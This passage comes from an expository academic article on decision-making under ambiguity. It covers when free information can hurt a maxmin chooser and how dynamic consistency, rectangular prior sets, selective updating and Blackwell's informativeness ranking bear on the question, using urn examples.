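Prior-by-prior updating leads to the first of these contradictions. Maximum-likelihood updating, another well-known rule, leads to the second. It keeps only the distributions that gave the news the highest probability. "Not green" was most likely if the urn held 45 blue balls, so after hearing it the chooser gives blue a probability of 3/5 and red 2/5. In the choice between the two-colour bets, they therefore stick to blue and have no reason to avoid the news. But in the choice between plain red and plain blue, they switch from red, worth 1/3 beforehand, to blue, worth 1/6, so they would pay up to 1/6 to avoid the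 news.

The first two lines of argument in effect derive Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same payoff in some event, changing that shared payoff must not change how the acts are ranked. Ellsberg's preferences violate it, because raising the payoff on green from 0 to 1 reverses the ranking of red and blue. Siniscalchi proves that, given consequentialism and complete, transitive preferences, dynamic consistency holds exactly when the initial preferences obey the sure-thing principle for the signals in question and the later preferences follow from them by Bayesian updating. He calls this a folk theorem that goes back to Savage, and concludes that dynamic inconsistency is normal outside expected utility.

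The smooth ambiguity model, a popular alternative to maxmin, is also affected. It averages over the possible distributions, with extra weight on the bad ones, whereas maxmin considers only the worst. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that it can satisfy both requirements in a narrower range of cases than one might expect.

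The chooser cannot keep both principles and the original preference for blue-or-green. Epstein and Schneider keep both principles by enlarging the prior set, which reverses that preference. The other responses leave the prior set and the original preference unchanged, and differ in what the chooser does when the plan conflicts with the later preference.

### Naive choice

A naive chooser doesn't foresee that they will change their mind. They find that the plan "blue if the ball isn't green" is worth 2/3, so they see no harm in listening. But when they hear "not green", they bet on red instead.

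Such a person never refuses free information, but only because they are wrong about what they will do with it. They end up with the same plan, worth 1/2 beforehand, that someone who correctly predicted their own choices would have paid to avoid. They are also easy to exploit. Suppose they start with the red-or-green bet. They would pay 0.10 to exchange it for blue-or-green, since 2/3 − 0.10 is more than 1/2. If the ball is green, they win 1 but have wasted the 0.10. If they learn that it isn't green, they would pay another 0.05 to change from blue to red, since 2/5 − 0.05 is more than 1/3. They now hold the bet they started with and are 0.15 poorer. Whatever the colour of the ball, they would have done better to keep their original bet.

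### Sophisticated choice

Sophisticated choosers, like the ones in the two-urn problem and the coin toss, foresee that they will change their minds. They refuse the first exchange because they know they would pay for the second. They also refuse the free information, or pay up to 1/6 to avoid it. Sophisticated choice preserves consequentialism, since the later choice depends only on what can still happen, but it gives up dynamic consistency.

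More options can make the chooser worse off, just as more information can. If the news will arrive whether they want it or not, they would pay up to 1/6 to have the bet on red withdrawn, even though they know they will wish they still had it if they hear "not green".

Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and many economists have since modelled a person's decisions over time as a game between successive selves. On that view it is hard to say whether withdrawing the bet on red does the person any good, because the earlier self is glad of it and the later self isn't. Siniscalchi tries to do without multiple selves by starting from one person's initial preferences over whole decision trees, which describe everything the person will learn and every choice they will have. Suppose that someone who is going to hear the news values the problem at 2/3 if only blue will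 be available after "not green", at 1/2 if only red will be, and at 1/2 if both will be. They prefer having only blue to having only red, but value having both no more than having only red, so they must expect to choose red. An observer could infer this expectation from their choices between trees before anyone draws a ball.

If this person pays to have the bet on red withdrawn, Siniscalchi can say that doing so serves their interests, because in his account only their initial preferences count. That is convenient for judging policy, but it gives no weight to how the person will feel after the news.

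Sophisticated choice also needs a rule for ties. If the chooser knew that there were at least 20 blue balls, rather than at least 15, the worst cases for red and blue after "not green" would both be 2/5. Siniscalchi assumes that in a tie people follow the plan they liked best beforehand, which here is blue. Listening is then worth 2/3, so nothing is lost. If the chooser knew only that there were at least 19, they would prefer red after "not green", and the full loss of 1/6 would return. The obvious alternative to Siniscalchi's assumption, that later indifference must always imply earlier indifference, is too strong. Under mild conditions it implies the sure-thing principle, which would again rule out Ellsberg's preferences.

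### Sticking to the plan

The remaining response is to give up consequentialism in order to keep dynamic consistency. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued for this when probabilities are known. For someone who doesn't maximise expected utility, how good one branch of a gamble is depends on what the other branches offer. Machina thought it a mistake to evaluate such a person's later choices as if the other branches had never existed. A chooser who took blue-or-green ran a risk on green as well as on blue, and the two risks offset each other. On Machina's view, the risk they ran on green still counts after they learn that the ball isn't green.

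The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related idea called resolute choice. A resolute chooser carries out the plan that was best at the start, even if they would now prefer to do something else. In the urn problem, they bet on blue because they had planned to. This removes the reason for refusing information, but McClennen didn't specify how people manage to act against their present preference.

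Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, offer a way for a maxmin chooser to stick to the plan without a struggle. After a signal, the chooser applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the prior set, selected so that the planned act is still the best choice. Of the several ways to select them, the most cautious keeps as many distributions as possible.

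In the three-colour urn, suppose the plan is blue-or-green. A bet on blue does at least as well as a bet on red if the urn holds at least 30 blue balls. After hearing "not green", the chooser therefore keeps the distributions with 30 to 45 blue balls and drops those with 15 to 29. Blue's probability is now between 1/2 and 3/5, so its worst case is 1/2, while red's is still 2/5. The chooser bets on blue as planned. Listening is worth 2/3, the same as not listening, so the chooser would pay nothing to avoid it.

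If the choice had been between plain red and plain blue, the chooser would have planned to bet on red. They would then have kept the distributions with 15 to 30 blue balls and given red a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. So the same person, hearing the same news about the same urn, concludes that blue is at least as likely as red in one case and at most as likely in the other. The two cases differ only in what the bets would have paid on a color that the person knows wasn't drawn.

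Hanany and Klibanoff show that the chooser can't in general avoid this by keeping only the distribution with exactly 30 blue balls, even though it makes red and blue equally likely and so supports both plans here. Their counterexample, adapted to this urn, adds a third option to each problem. It pays 0.55 on red or blue, and on green it pays the same as the other two bets. Before learning anything, the chooser still prefers red in one problem and blue-or-green in the other. But if red and blue are equally likely after "not green", a certain 0.55 beats a bet on either. To stick to the plan, the chooser must give blue a probability of at most 0.45 in the first problem and at least 0.55 in the second, and no single updated set of distributions does both.

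The same paper shows that the updated beliefs must sometimes depend on which options the chooser turned down when making the plan, as well as on the plan itself. The chooser also cannot preserve every ranking they had beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the best plan remain best, because several natural stronger requirements rule out every updating rule. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach from maxmin to ambiguity-averse preferences in general.

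This is a serious drawback if the prior set represents what the chooser believes. Learning that the ball isn't green doesn't rule out an urn with 20 blue balls, but the chooser drops that possibility because it would make the plan look bad. Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge that, psychologically, dynamic consistency can be seen as a kind of rationalisation. Siniscalchi objects that the same information may then seem to remove ambiguity in one decision problem but not in another, although most people think ambiguity depends on what information one has.

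The drawback is smaller if the prior set is just a device for describing choices. Selective updating then describes someone who keeps to a good plan, and it has an advantage over sophisticated choice. The chooser in Hanany and Klibanoff's model can act on both of Ellsberg's preferences even when they are going to hear the news, whereas a sophisticated chooser can't, because after "not green" they make the same choice in both problems.

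### Wakker's converse

In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) argues for the converse of Good's theorem, that anyone who departs from expected utility in a certain way will sometimes turn down free information. His argument concerns known probabilities, so it doesn't depend on ambiguity.

The condition at issue is independence, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for known probabilities. Under independence, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should also prefer a one-in-four chance of playing the first to a one-in-four chance of playing the second, provided you get the same thing in both cases if you don't get to play. Someone violates this if she prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of prospects is the first pair with a one-in-four chance of getting to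 play.

Suppose one draw determines whether she gets to play, and she can learn the result before choosing. If she learns that she will play, she takes the certain $3,000, so listening gives her a 25% chance of $3,000 overall. If she doesn't listen, she chooses the other lottery and has a 20% chance of $4,000. She prefers the 20% chance of $4,000, so she declines the information. The three-colour urn has the same structure, because the choice between red and blue matters only if the ball is not green.

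Wakker states most of his assumptions explicitly. The person can compare any two lotteries, and her preferences are transitive and continuous. The information is free and changes only her probabilities, and she neither likes nor dislikes analysing the problem. She foresees her later choice but can't commit in advance to a different one. Wakker stresses that he doesn't assume dynamic consistency, so she may well disagree beforehand with the choice she will make later.

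A violation of independence means only that there is some free information she would decline, and she may still welcome plenty of other information. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that the result requires a single event to settle both lotteries. Suppose instead that each lottery had its own draw to decide whether it would be played, and that she could learn both results. She could then choose whichever lottery was being played, and take the $3,000 if both were. That would give her a 25% chance of $3,000 and a further 15% chance of $4,000, which she might well prefer to a 20% chance of $4,000.

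Wakker hoped his result would count in favour of independence, which raises the separate question of whether refusing information is irrational. But the argument also relies on consequentialism, the assumption that once the decision-maker knows she will play, she ranks the two lotteries as she would have if someone had offered them to her outright. Machina rejects this assumption. A person who chooses as he recommends would violate independence, listen to the result of the draw, and then take the 80% chance of $4,000 as planned.

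## Does choosing the right set of priors remove the problem?

A maxmin chooser can keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism if their set of priors is what Epstein and Schneider call rectangular. Suppose we form a new distribution by taking the probabilities of a signal's outcomes from one prior in the set, and the beliefs given each outcome from any prior in the set, possibly a different one for each outcome. The set is rectangular for that signal if it contains every distribution formed this way.

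For a signal with two possible values, such as "green" and "not green", a distribution P has three parts. There is the probability α of the first value, a distribution μ₁ over the states given the first value, and a distribution μ₂ given the second, so that P = αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂. Let A be the range of α across the prior set C, and let M₁ and M₂ be the sets that prior-by-prior updating produces after each value. In the notation of Savochkin and colleagues, C is rectangular if

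C = {αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ : α in A, μ₁ in M₁, μ₂ in M₂}.

Any prior set lies inside the set on the right, because each distribution is a combination of its own three parts. The condition requires the prior set to also contain the combinations whose parts come from different distributions. In the two-urn problem, urn X is all white under one distribution and urn Y is all white under another. Combining them gives a distribution under which neither urn has any black marbles. The chooser knows there are ten black marbles, so the combination isn't in their prior set, and the set isn't rectangular.

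Worst-case choice can be treated as a game against an adversary who picks the distribution. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes an adversary who knows the signal when picking from one who doesn't. In the two-urn problem as Bradley and Steele describe it, the adversary fills the urns before the coin lands and can't change them afterward. Under a rectangular set, the adversary can refill the urns after learning which one the coin picked.

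Suppose someone satisfies consequentialism and follows the maxmin rule both before and after every signal. Epstein and Schneider proved that this person is dynamically consistent if and only if their prior set is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. The theorem also assumes that no distribution in the set rules out any state, and that attitudes to known risks don't change over time. It therefore also supports prior-by-prior updating over rival rules, as its counterpart under expected utility supports Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, with observing earlier, in a more special setting, that a rectangular set guarantees dynamic consistency.

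### Why information then can't hurt

Write V(f) for the worst-case value of act f before the signal, and V₁(f) and V₂(f) for its worst-case values after each signal. Under a rectangular set,

V(f) = min over α in A of [αV₁(f) + (1 − α)V₂(f)].

The chooser finds V(f) by taking the worst combination of α, μ₁ and μ₂. Because the set is rectangular, the choice of μ₁ doesn't restrict μ₂ or α, so the chooser can find the worst case after each signal separately. An act's value is then the worst average of its later values, so valuing the plan and folding back always give the same answer.

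Now let f* be the best act without the signal. After the first signal the chooser picks some act g₁ with V₁(g₁) ≥ V₁(f*), and after the second some act g₂ with V₂(g₂) ≥ V₂(f*). So for every α,

αV₁(g₁) + (1 − α)V₂(g₂) ≥ αV₁(f*) + (1 − α)V₂(f*).

If one quantity is at least as large as another for every α, its minimum is at least as large as the other's minimum. The minimum of the left side is the value of listening, and the minimum of the right side is V(f*), the value of not listening. A free signal is therefore never worth less than zero. This is Good's proof with "worst average" in place of "average", and it also works for signals with more than two values.

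The converse also holds for any closed and convex prior set that the chooser updates prior by prior. If the set isn't rectangular for a signal, there is always some choice in which that signal does harm. This is because some act f is then worth more beforehand than the worst average of its later values. Suppose the chooser can instead take an alternative that pays, after each signal, a sure amount slightly above what f will then be worth. They will take the sure amount after either signal. Beforehand, though, they value these sure amounts at barely more than the worst average, which is less than they think f is worth, so they would pay not to hear the signal.

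### What it costs in the three-colour urn

In Epstein and Schneider's urn, which has 30 red balls and 15 to 45 blue ones, the probability of "not green" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of red given "not green" ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. These probabilities move in opposite directions, because more blue balls make "not green" more likely and make red a smaller share of the non-green balls.

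Epstein and Schneider remove this link, so that any figure in the first range can be paired with any figure in the second. This gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The enlarged set has four extreme members, shown here as urns of 90 balls.

| Probability of "not green" | Probability of red given "not green" | Red | Blue | Green | In the original set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
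| 5/6 | 2/5 | 30 | 45 | 15 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 45 | Yes |
| 5/6 | 2/3 | 50 | 25 | 15 | No |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 18 | 27 | 45 | No |

The urn with 50 red balls combines the chance of green from the urn with 45 blue balls with the split between red and blue from the urn with 15 blue balls. It is now in the prior set, even though the chooser knows that there are exactly 30 red balls.

| Bet | Worst-case value, original set | Worst-case value, enlarged set |
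|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

Blue-or-green was a perfect hedge because red had a probability of exactly 1/3. In the enlarged set, red's probability can be as high as 5/9, so blue-or-green is no longer a perfect hedge and is worth only 4/9. Red-or-green keeps its value because its worst case, the urn with 45 blue balls, was already in the original set. The chooser now prefers red-or-green to blue-or-green before the news, as they will if they hear "not green". They still prefer red to blue, so their two preferences fit the sure-thing principle and no longer show Ellsberg's pattern.

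The news no longer hurts because the chooser has given up the hedge in advance, and the value of not listening has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. Listening is worth 1/2 under either set, because both sets give the same beliefs after each signal and the chooser bets on red after "not green" in both cases.

The same thing happens in the two-urn problem. The enlarged set includes the case where both urns are all white, so the bet is worth −1 even to someone who won't hear the name of the urn. The chooser declines the bet whether or not they hear the name, and so passes up an expected value of exactly 1 however the colours are split. In the coin-toss example, the enlarged set includes distributions in which the ball is probably red after heads and probably black after tails, as if the coin could change what is in the urn. The value of the coin bet falls from 0.10 to −0.30, so the chooser takes the sure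 0.05 whether or not they see the coin.

The enlargement can't make the chooser better off, as judged by the original prior set. It doesn't change what they choose after the signal. It can only change what they choose beforehand, and a chooser using the original set already picks the best of those options by that set's standard.

Another difficulty is that Epstein and Schneider take as fixed what the chooser will learn and when, but here the chooser is deciding whether to listen. Suppose the chooser enlarges the set only if they are going to hear the news. Then not listening is again worth 2/3 and listening is worth 1/2, so they again refuse the information. To avoid this, they must use the enlarged set even if they will never hear the news and so have no later change of mind to guard against.

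### A different set for each signal

Whether a set of priors is rectangular depends on the signal. The original set for the three-colour urn is already rectangular when the signal is whether the ball is red. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, and blue's share of the remaining probability ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. Because the distributions all agree on the probability of red, combining that probability from one with blue's share from another always gives a distribution already in the set. Learning whether the ball is red can therefore never hurt.

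Epstein and Schneider point out that the enlarged set lacks this property. Some of its members give red a probability of 1/5, and others give blue 3/4 of the probability not assigned to red. Combining these would give blue a probability of 3/5, but no distribution in the enlarged set puts it above 1/2. The chooser has therefore become vulnerable to news about red by protecting themselves against news about green. A set that is safe for both signals would have to be even larger.

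Nobody can avoid this problem by preparing for every possible flow of information. Epstein and Le Breton showed in 1993 that dynamic consistency for every such flow rules out sensitivity to ambiguity, as Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017) note in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*. Anyone who is consistent in this way must choose as if they had a single probability for each event.

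Statisticians face a version of the same problem. They usually start with a set of priors about some unknown quantity and a model of how the data depend on it. The resulting set of joint distributions is rectangular for someone who learns the quantity first and then the data, but statisticians see the data first. Lim's *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) draws on work by Ellis to show that, if the model never rules out any data, such a set is rectangular for both orders only if the statistician starts with a single prior. A similar difficulty arises in games. In *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014), two players have beliefs about what a third will do, but they will learn different things about it. Each needs a differently shaped set to be dynamically consistent, so it is hard for them to have the same beliefs.

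### Beliefs about the next step

Rectangularity is a much weaker constraint on someone whose beliefs concern only what will happen next. They can choose any range of probabilities for the next step after each possible history, and these ranges together determine exactly one rectangular set.

Epstein and Schneider's simplest case is an ambiguous random walk. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The probability of a step up lies between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ measures the ambiguity. This range stays the same whatever the earlier steps were. If κ is 0, this is an ordinary random walk.

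Let κ be 0.2, so that the range is 0.4 to 0.6. Two steps involve three ranges, one for the first step and one for the second step after each outcome of the first. The rectangular set contains every combination of probabilities from these ranges. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the walk is back at zero after two steps. It pays only if the second step reverses the first, and the worst-case probability of that is 0.4 whether the first step was up or down. The bet is therefore worth 0.4 both before and after the first step.

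Another person thinks that both steps have the same unknown probability p of going up, between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet wins with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. But once this person sees the first step, the worst-case probability of winning is 0.4, as it was for the chooser with the rectangular set. If they can take a sure 0.45 instead, they will choose the bet without seeing the first step and the sure payment after seeing it. They would pay up to 0.03 not to look. The chooser with the rectangular set takes the sure payment in both cases, so looking does them no harm.

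These two people have different beliefs about the walk. One thinks a single coin with an unknown bias is tossed twice. The other thinks each toss uses a new coin, whose bias may be unrelated to the last one's. The rectangular set describes what the second person believes, without anything added.

A drawback of the new-coin picture is that nobody can learn from experience. After a thousand steps, the range is still 0.4 to 0.6. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, compare this kind of ambiguity to drawing from a new Ellsberg urn in each period. Rectangularity doesn't require the range to stay fixed, because the range for the next step may depend on the history. In another of Epstein and Schneider's examples, the range widens after a run of surprises and then narrows gradually. Epstein and Schneider think dynamic consistency is natural in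 models of this sort, which are common in macroeconomics and finance, but they accept that it is a problem in Ellsberg's urn.

### A limit on the whole distribution

Some prior sets contain every distribution that is close enough to a reference model. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, which is zero for the reference model and grows as a distribution moves away from it. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use such sets in their work on robust control, a method for finding policies that still do reasonably well if the model behind them is somewhat wrong.

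These sets aren't rectangular, because the limit applies to the distribution as a whole. The more a distribution worsens the odds after one signal, the less it can worsen them after another.

Suppose the signal is a fair coin toss, and in the reference model a bet has a 0.5 chance of winning after either result. Lowering this chance to 0.4 after both results uses about 0.02 of relative entropy. Lowering it only after heads uses half as much, because heads comes up half the time. If the limit on relative entropy is just over 0.01, the chance of winning can be 0.4 after heads or 0.4 after tails, but not both. The worst distribution overall gives a chance of about 0.43 after each result. The bet is therefore worth about 0.43 before the toss and 0.40 after it, whichever way the coin lands. Someone who could take a sure 0.41 instead would prefer not to see the result.

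One remedy, which Epstein and Schneider suggest, is to limit beliefs about each step separately. If the chance of winning can be as low as 0.4 after heads, whatever the chance is after tails, the set of priors is rectangular and the bet is worth 0.40 from the start. Lim reaches a similar conclusion for statistics, using a test for whether worst-case choice after seeing the data is justified. An entropy limit on the beliefs that the data can't settle passes if it is applied separately within each group of possibilities that the data can't distinguish, but not if it is applied to the whole prior at once.

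Hansen and Sargent keep the overall limit but change the updating rule. After each signal, they shrink the set of priors so that the plan that was best at the start remains best. This resembles Hanany and Klibanoff's approach and has a similar drawback. In Epstein and Schneider's example, a saver has the same wealth and the same future options in two situations, but chooses differently in each because of what prices would have been in an event that didn't happen.

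### Distributions that nobody believes

Some rectangular sets are chosen because they fit the decision-maker's beliefs, as with the random walk, but others are made by enlarging a set that isn't rectangular. Epstein and Schneider defend the enlargement by distinguishing the set of probability laws that the decision-maker thinks possible from the set that the maxmin rule uses to represent their choices. Only the latter includes the effects of reasoning about the future, such as working backwards from later decisions. On this view, a decision-maker who uses the urn with 50 red balls doesn't think that urn is possible, but includes it because they have taken account of how they will judge the bets later.

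Epstein and Schneider make this argument for entropy-based sets. They can't think of any intuitive choice that enlarging the set would reverse, though they say they can't prove there isn't one. In the three-colour urn, however, the enlargement does reverse such a choice, the preference for blue-or-green that the maxmin rule was meant to explain.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the prior set as a panel of experts, each with a veto, and the enlargement as adding experts. Each new expert combines one member's view of how likely each signal is with a member's updated view for each signal. These views can come from different members. Their example is about climate sensitivity, which is how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Every expert gives low sensitivity a probability of 1/3, but they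 know nothing about how the remaining 2/3 divides between medium and high. One policy pays off if sensitivity is medium or high, so it has a 2/3 chance of success. A second pays off if sensitivity is low or high, so its chance of success could be as low as 1/3. The experts will later learn whether sensitivity is high.

After the enlargement, the first policy's worst case is 0 and the second's is still 1/3, so the panel switches to the second. One of the new experts gives low sensitivity a probability of 1/9, which every original member would reject. Bastianello and colleagues reply that the other way to avoid inconsistency is to rely on a single expert, and that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best one. That is a fair reason not to shrink the panel, but a weaker reason to let invented members rule out a policy when they disagree with all the real members about the one thing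 the real members agree on.

Riedel and colleagues call the extra distributions "overselection". They see it as a sign of sophistication in someone who foresees a conflict between their information and their later choices and changes their initial preferences just enough to avoid it. Under two further axioms, the set used for choice must lie within the smallest rectangular set that contains the information, so there is no overselection if the information is already rectangular.

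Lim objects that the prior set is supposed to express the decision-maker's uncertainty, so the way they make decisions shouldn't add to it. In his example, an official must use a study of a different population to decide whether to approve a policy. The policy's effect there was −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect in the official's own population may differ from it by up to 1. The official believes these differences cancel out on average, so the expected effect of approving is 0 under every prior. The study's data point to the correct one of the two effects with probability p.

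If the official evaluates approval by its worst case after each possible result and then averages the two, the value of approval is −(2p − 1), so a better study makes approval look worse before anyone has seen a result. With useless data, where p is 1/2, the value is 0. With perfect data it is −1, because the calculation assumes an effect of −3 if the study finds harm and only 1 if it finds a benefit. An official who believes that the average effect is 0 can't believe both.

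Lim tests whether averaging the updated sets over the possible signals gives back the original prior set. He considers cases where every prior agrees on the probabilities of the data, as in the two-urn problem but not the three-colour urn. In these cases, a prior set passes exactly when both the priors agree on the probability of each group of possibilities that the data can't tell apart, and beliefs within one group don't restrict beliefs within another. The official's prior set fails because the belief that the differences cancel out links the two groups. Lim concludes that people shouldn't choose by the worst case after seeing the data when the test fails. His benchmark is to choose a whole plan in advance, which brings back the problem of sticking to it.

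### Other rules for choosing under ambiguity

Most other decision rules allow dynamic consistency only under narrower conditions than maxmin does. Savochkin and colleagues found three cases in which the smooth ambiguity model can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. In the first, there is no ambiguity about which signal will arrive. In the second, there is no ambiguity about what is true after each signal. In the third, there may be ambiguity about both, but the person's aversion to ambiguity must stay the same when every payoff rises by the same amount, and their beliefs must meet a further condition similar to rectangularity.

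Marinacci and colleagues derive a similar restriction for people who receive payoffs in every period and always prefer a plan that does better in every state. They also derive a "generalized rectangularity" condition for maxmin and several related rules, including the variational model, which gives less weight to implausible distributions instead of excluding them. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) extends rectangularity to people who minimise their worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between what they get and what they could have got.

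Sarin and Wakker found that under two families of rules that don't rely on sets of priors, rank-dependent and betweenness models, a person can depart from expected utility at only one stage of the decision.

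## Which information can hurt a worst-case chooser, and which cannot?

Whether free information can hurt a maxmin chooser depends on both the prior set and what the signal reveals. A signal that reveals every fact affecting the payoffs never has negative value, whatever the prior set, so only partial information can hurt.

To prove this, write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, and let a* be the best act without the signal. Someone who learns the state can pick the best act for it, and so gets m(s) = maxₐ u(a, s). This is at least u(a*, s) in every state, so its expected value is at least as high under every distribution P. The lowest of these expected values is then at least as high too:

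min over P of E_P[m(s)] ≥ min over P of E_P[u(a*, s)].

A decision is worth at least as much to someone who will learn the state as to someone who won't. Once the chooser knows the state, no ambiguity remains, so they need not fear making a pessimistic choice later. Valuing the plan and folding back also give the same value, because each act then has a definite payoff and there is no second worst case to take. The proof uses only one fact about maxmin, that raising an act's payoffs never lowers its value, so most other rules for ambiguity share the result.

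In the two-urn problem, the chooser can learn more and more before deciding whether to bet.

| What the chooser learns | Value of the decision | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| The name of the urn | 0 | −1 |
| The name, and how many black marbles that urn holds | 1 | 0 |
| The name, the number and the colour of the drawn marble | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each row adds information to the one above, yet the value first falls and then rises. Learning the name alone hurts the chooser, but also learning the number of black marbles removes the harm. The chooser then knows the exact probability of black, so the act that is best under one distribution is best under all of them. A signal can therefore be safe without revealing the state, as long as it leaves no ambiguity about the odds.

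Li gives another condition under which partial information can't hurt. Suppose the act the chooser would take without the signal pays the same amount in every state compatible with a given signal. Its value can't fall when the signal arrives, because the chooser then knows exactly what it pays, and they will switch only to something they rank at least as high. A sure payment meets this condition. If the sure payment in the coin-toss example were 0.12 instead of 0.05, the chooser would take it over the coin bet without looking, and looking couldn't hurt them.

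Free information may do no harm even to a chooser without a safe default. In one of Li's examples, an investor can buy an asset, sell it short or do neither. The asset will turn out to have a high or a low value, and the investor has only a range for the probability of each. A free signal indicates the correct value with a known probability above one half. If the investor was going to buy, the worst case is the lowest probability of a high value, both before and after the signal, so the signal doesn't break a hedge and the investor should collect it.

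### Blackwell's ranking of experiments

These conditions compare a signal with no signal. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare one signal with another. He called a source of signals an experiment, and described it by the probability of each signal in each state. By his definition, one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

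Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell’s Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, illustrate Blackwell's ranking with a firm about to launch a product. Either 10% or 20% of the public like the product, and the firm can ask one person or two. If it asks two, it can imitate a survey of one by reporting "like" if both people like the product, "dislike" if neither does, and the result of a fair coin toss if they disagree. If 10% of the public like the product, the chance of reporting "like" is 0.01 plus half of 0.18, which is 0.10, the same as if the firm had asked one person. The same rule gives 0.20 in the other state. Asking two people is therefore more informative than asking one. In matrix form, if p lists the signal probabilities of the better experiment and q those of the worse one, then q = pr, where the matrix r describes how noise is added.

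According to Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is worth at least as much as another to every expected-utility maximiser in every decision problem exactly when it is more informative in this sense. Someone with the more informative experiment can do at least as well by adding the noise that turns it into the other and then following any plan based on the other. If no noise turns the first experiment into the second, the second is worth more in some decision problem. Good's theorem is the special case in which the second experiment reveals nothing because its signals have the same probabilities in every state.

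Boğaçhan Çelen extended Blackwell's theorem to maxmin in 2012, and Li and Zhou extended it to almost every ambiguity-averse rule in use, including the smooth model. Both results assume commitment, which by itself guarantees that a free signal never hurts. They also assume that the decision-maker knows how likely each signal is in each state, so all the ambiguity is about the state.

A decision-maker who can commit to a plan never values a more informative experiment less, because it gives them a larger set of plans to choose from. The converse, that an experiment they always value at least as highly as another must be more informative, depends on their attitude to ambiguity. Li and Zhou describe an optimist who thinks every distribution is possible and judges each plan by its best case. She values every experiment equally, at the highest payoff any act could give in any state, so we can't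 tell from her preferences which experiment is more informative. The converse also fails for someone who is certain of the state, since no experiment is worth anything to them.

A committed maxmin chooser also gets diminishing returns from information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it is expected to move a reference belief, and assumes the chooser always gets the most useful experiment of each size. Under these assumptions, each additional unit is worth no more than the one before.

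### What changes without commitment

Heyen and Wiesenfarth (2014), in *Informativeness of Experiments for MEU* (maxmin expected utility), object to Çelen's formula for valuing an experiment because a maxmin chooser may not want to carry out the plan the formula selects. Their example has two acts and two states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 1 | 0 |
| Second act | −1 | 2 |

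The probability of state 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose a signal indicates the true state with probability 0.7. The best plan made in advance is to take the first act if the signal indicates state 1, and to use a fair coin to choose between the acts if it indicates state 2. This plan has an expected payoff of 0.7 in both states, so it is a perfect hedge.

But once the signal has arrived, the chooser prefers a different hedge, taking the first act with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, which has an expected payoff of 1/2 in both states. They would choose this hedge whichever state the signal indicates, and also with no signal. The signal is therefore worth 0.2 if the chooser can commit and nothing otherwise.

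Heyen and Wiesenfarth propose folding back instead, so that the value of an experiment reflects what the chooser will do. They wrote that a proof of Blackwell's theorem for this value was "still pending". The urn with red, blue and green balls shows that the theorem does not hold for every set of priors. Learning whether the ball is green is more informative in Blackwell's sense than learning nothing, but it lowers the value of the urn problem even if the chooser may toss a coin between red and blue.

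Blackwell's ranking still holds for some prior sets. Li and Zhou note that their results hold without commitment if the prior set is rectangular for both experiments being compared. Lim proves a similar result for prior sets that pass his averaging test. A more informative experiment is then at least as valuable as a less informative one to someone who chooses by the worst case after seeing the data, whether or not they can randomise.

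### Refusing information without changing one's mind

In the two-urn problem, the chooser refuses information because they foresee a choice that they would now like to prevent. That refusal comes from dynamic inconsistency, but Li shows that a dynamically consistent person can also prefer not to know.

Li starts from four properties that a theory of choice under ambiguity can't combine: dynamic consistency, consequentialism, freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity in one-off choices, and reduction. Under reduction, a person judges an act only by its final payoff in each state, regardless of the order in which news arrives. Li gives up reduction, whereas Epstein and Schneider gave up some of the freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, Siniscalchi gave up dynamic consistency, and Hanany and Klibanoff gave up consequentialism.

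The person in Li's model ranks acts differently depending on what she expects to learn. In the urn with red, green and yellow balls, she prefers a bet on green-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow if she expects no news. If she expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, folding back lowers the value of the first bet to 0 and leaves the second at 1/3. She then prefers red-or-yellow, and still does if she hears "not yellow". Her ranking never reverses after the news, because she has already taken the news into account. But if someone gives her the green-or-yellow bet to hold, she would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow.

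Li proves that such a person is averse to partial information exactly when her preferences satisfy a condition called Event Complementarity. For any act f and event E, let x be the sure payoff that she would find exactly as good as f if she knew that E had happened. Let g be the act that pays x on E and the same as f everywhere else. Event Complementarity requires that she like f at least as much as g when she expects no news.

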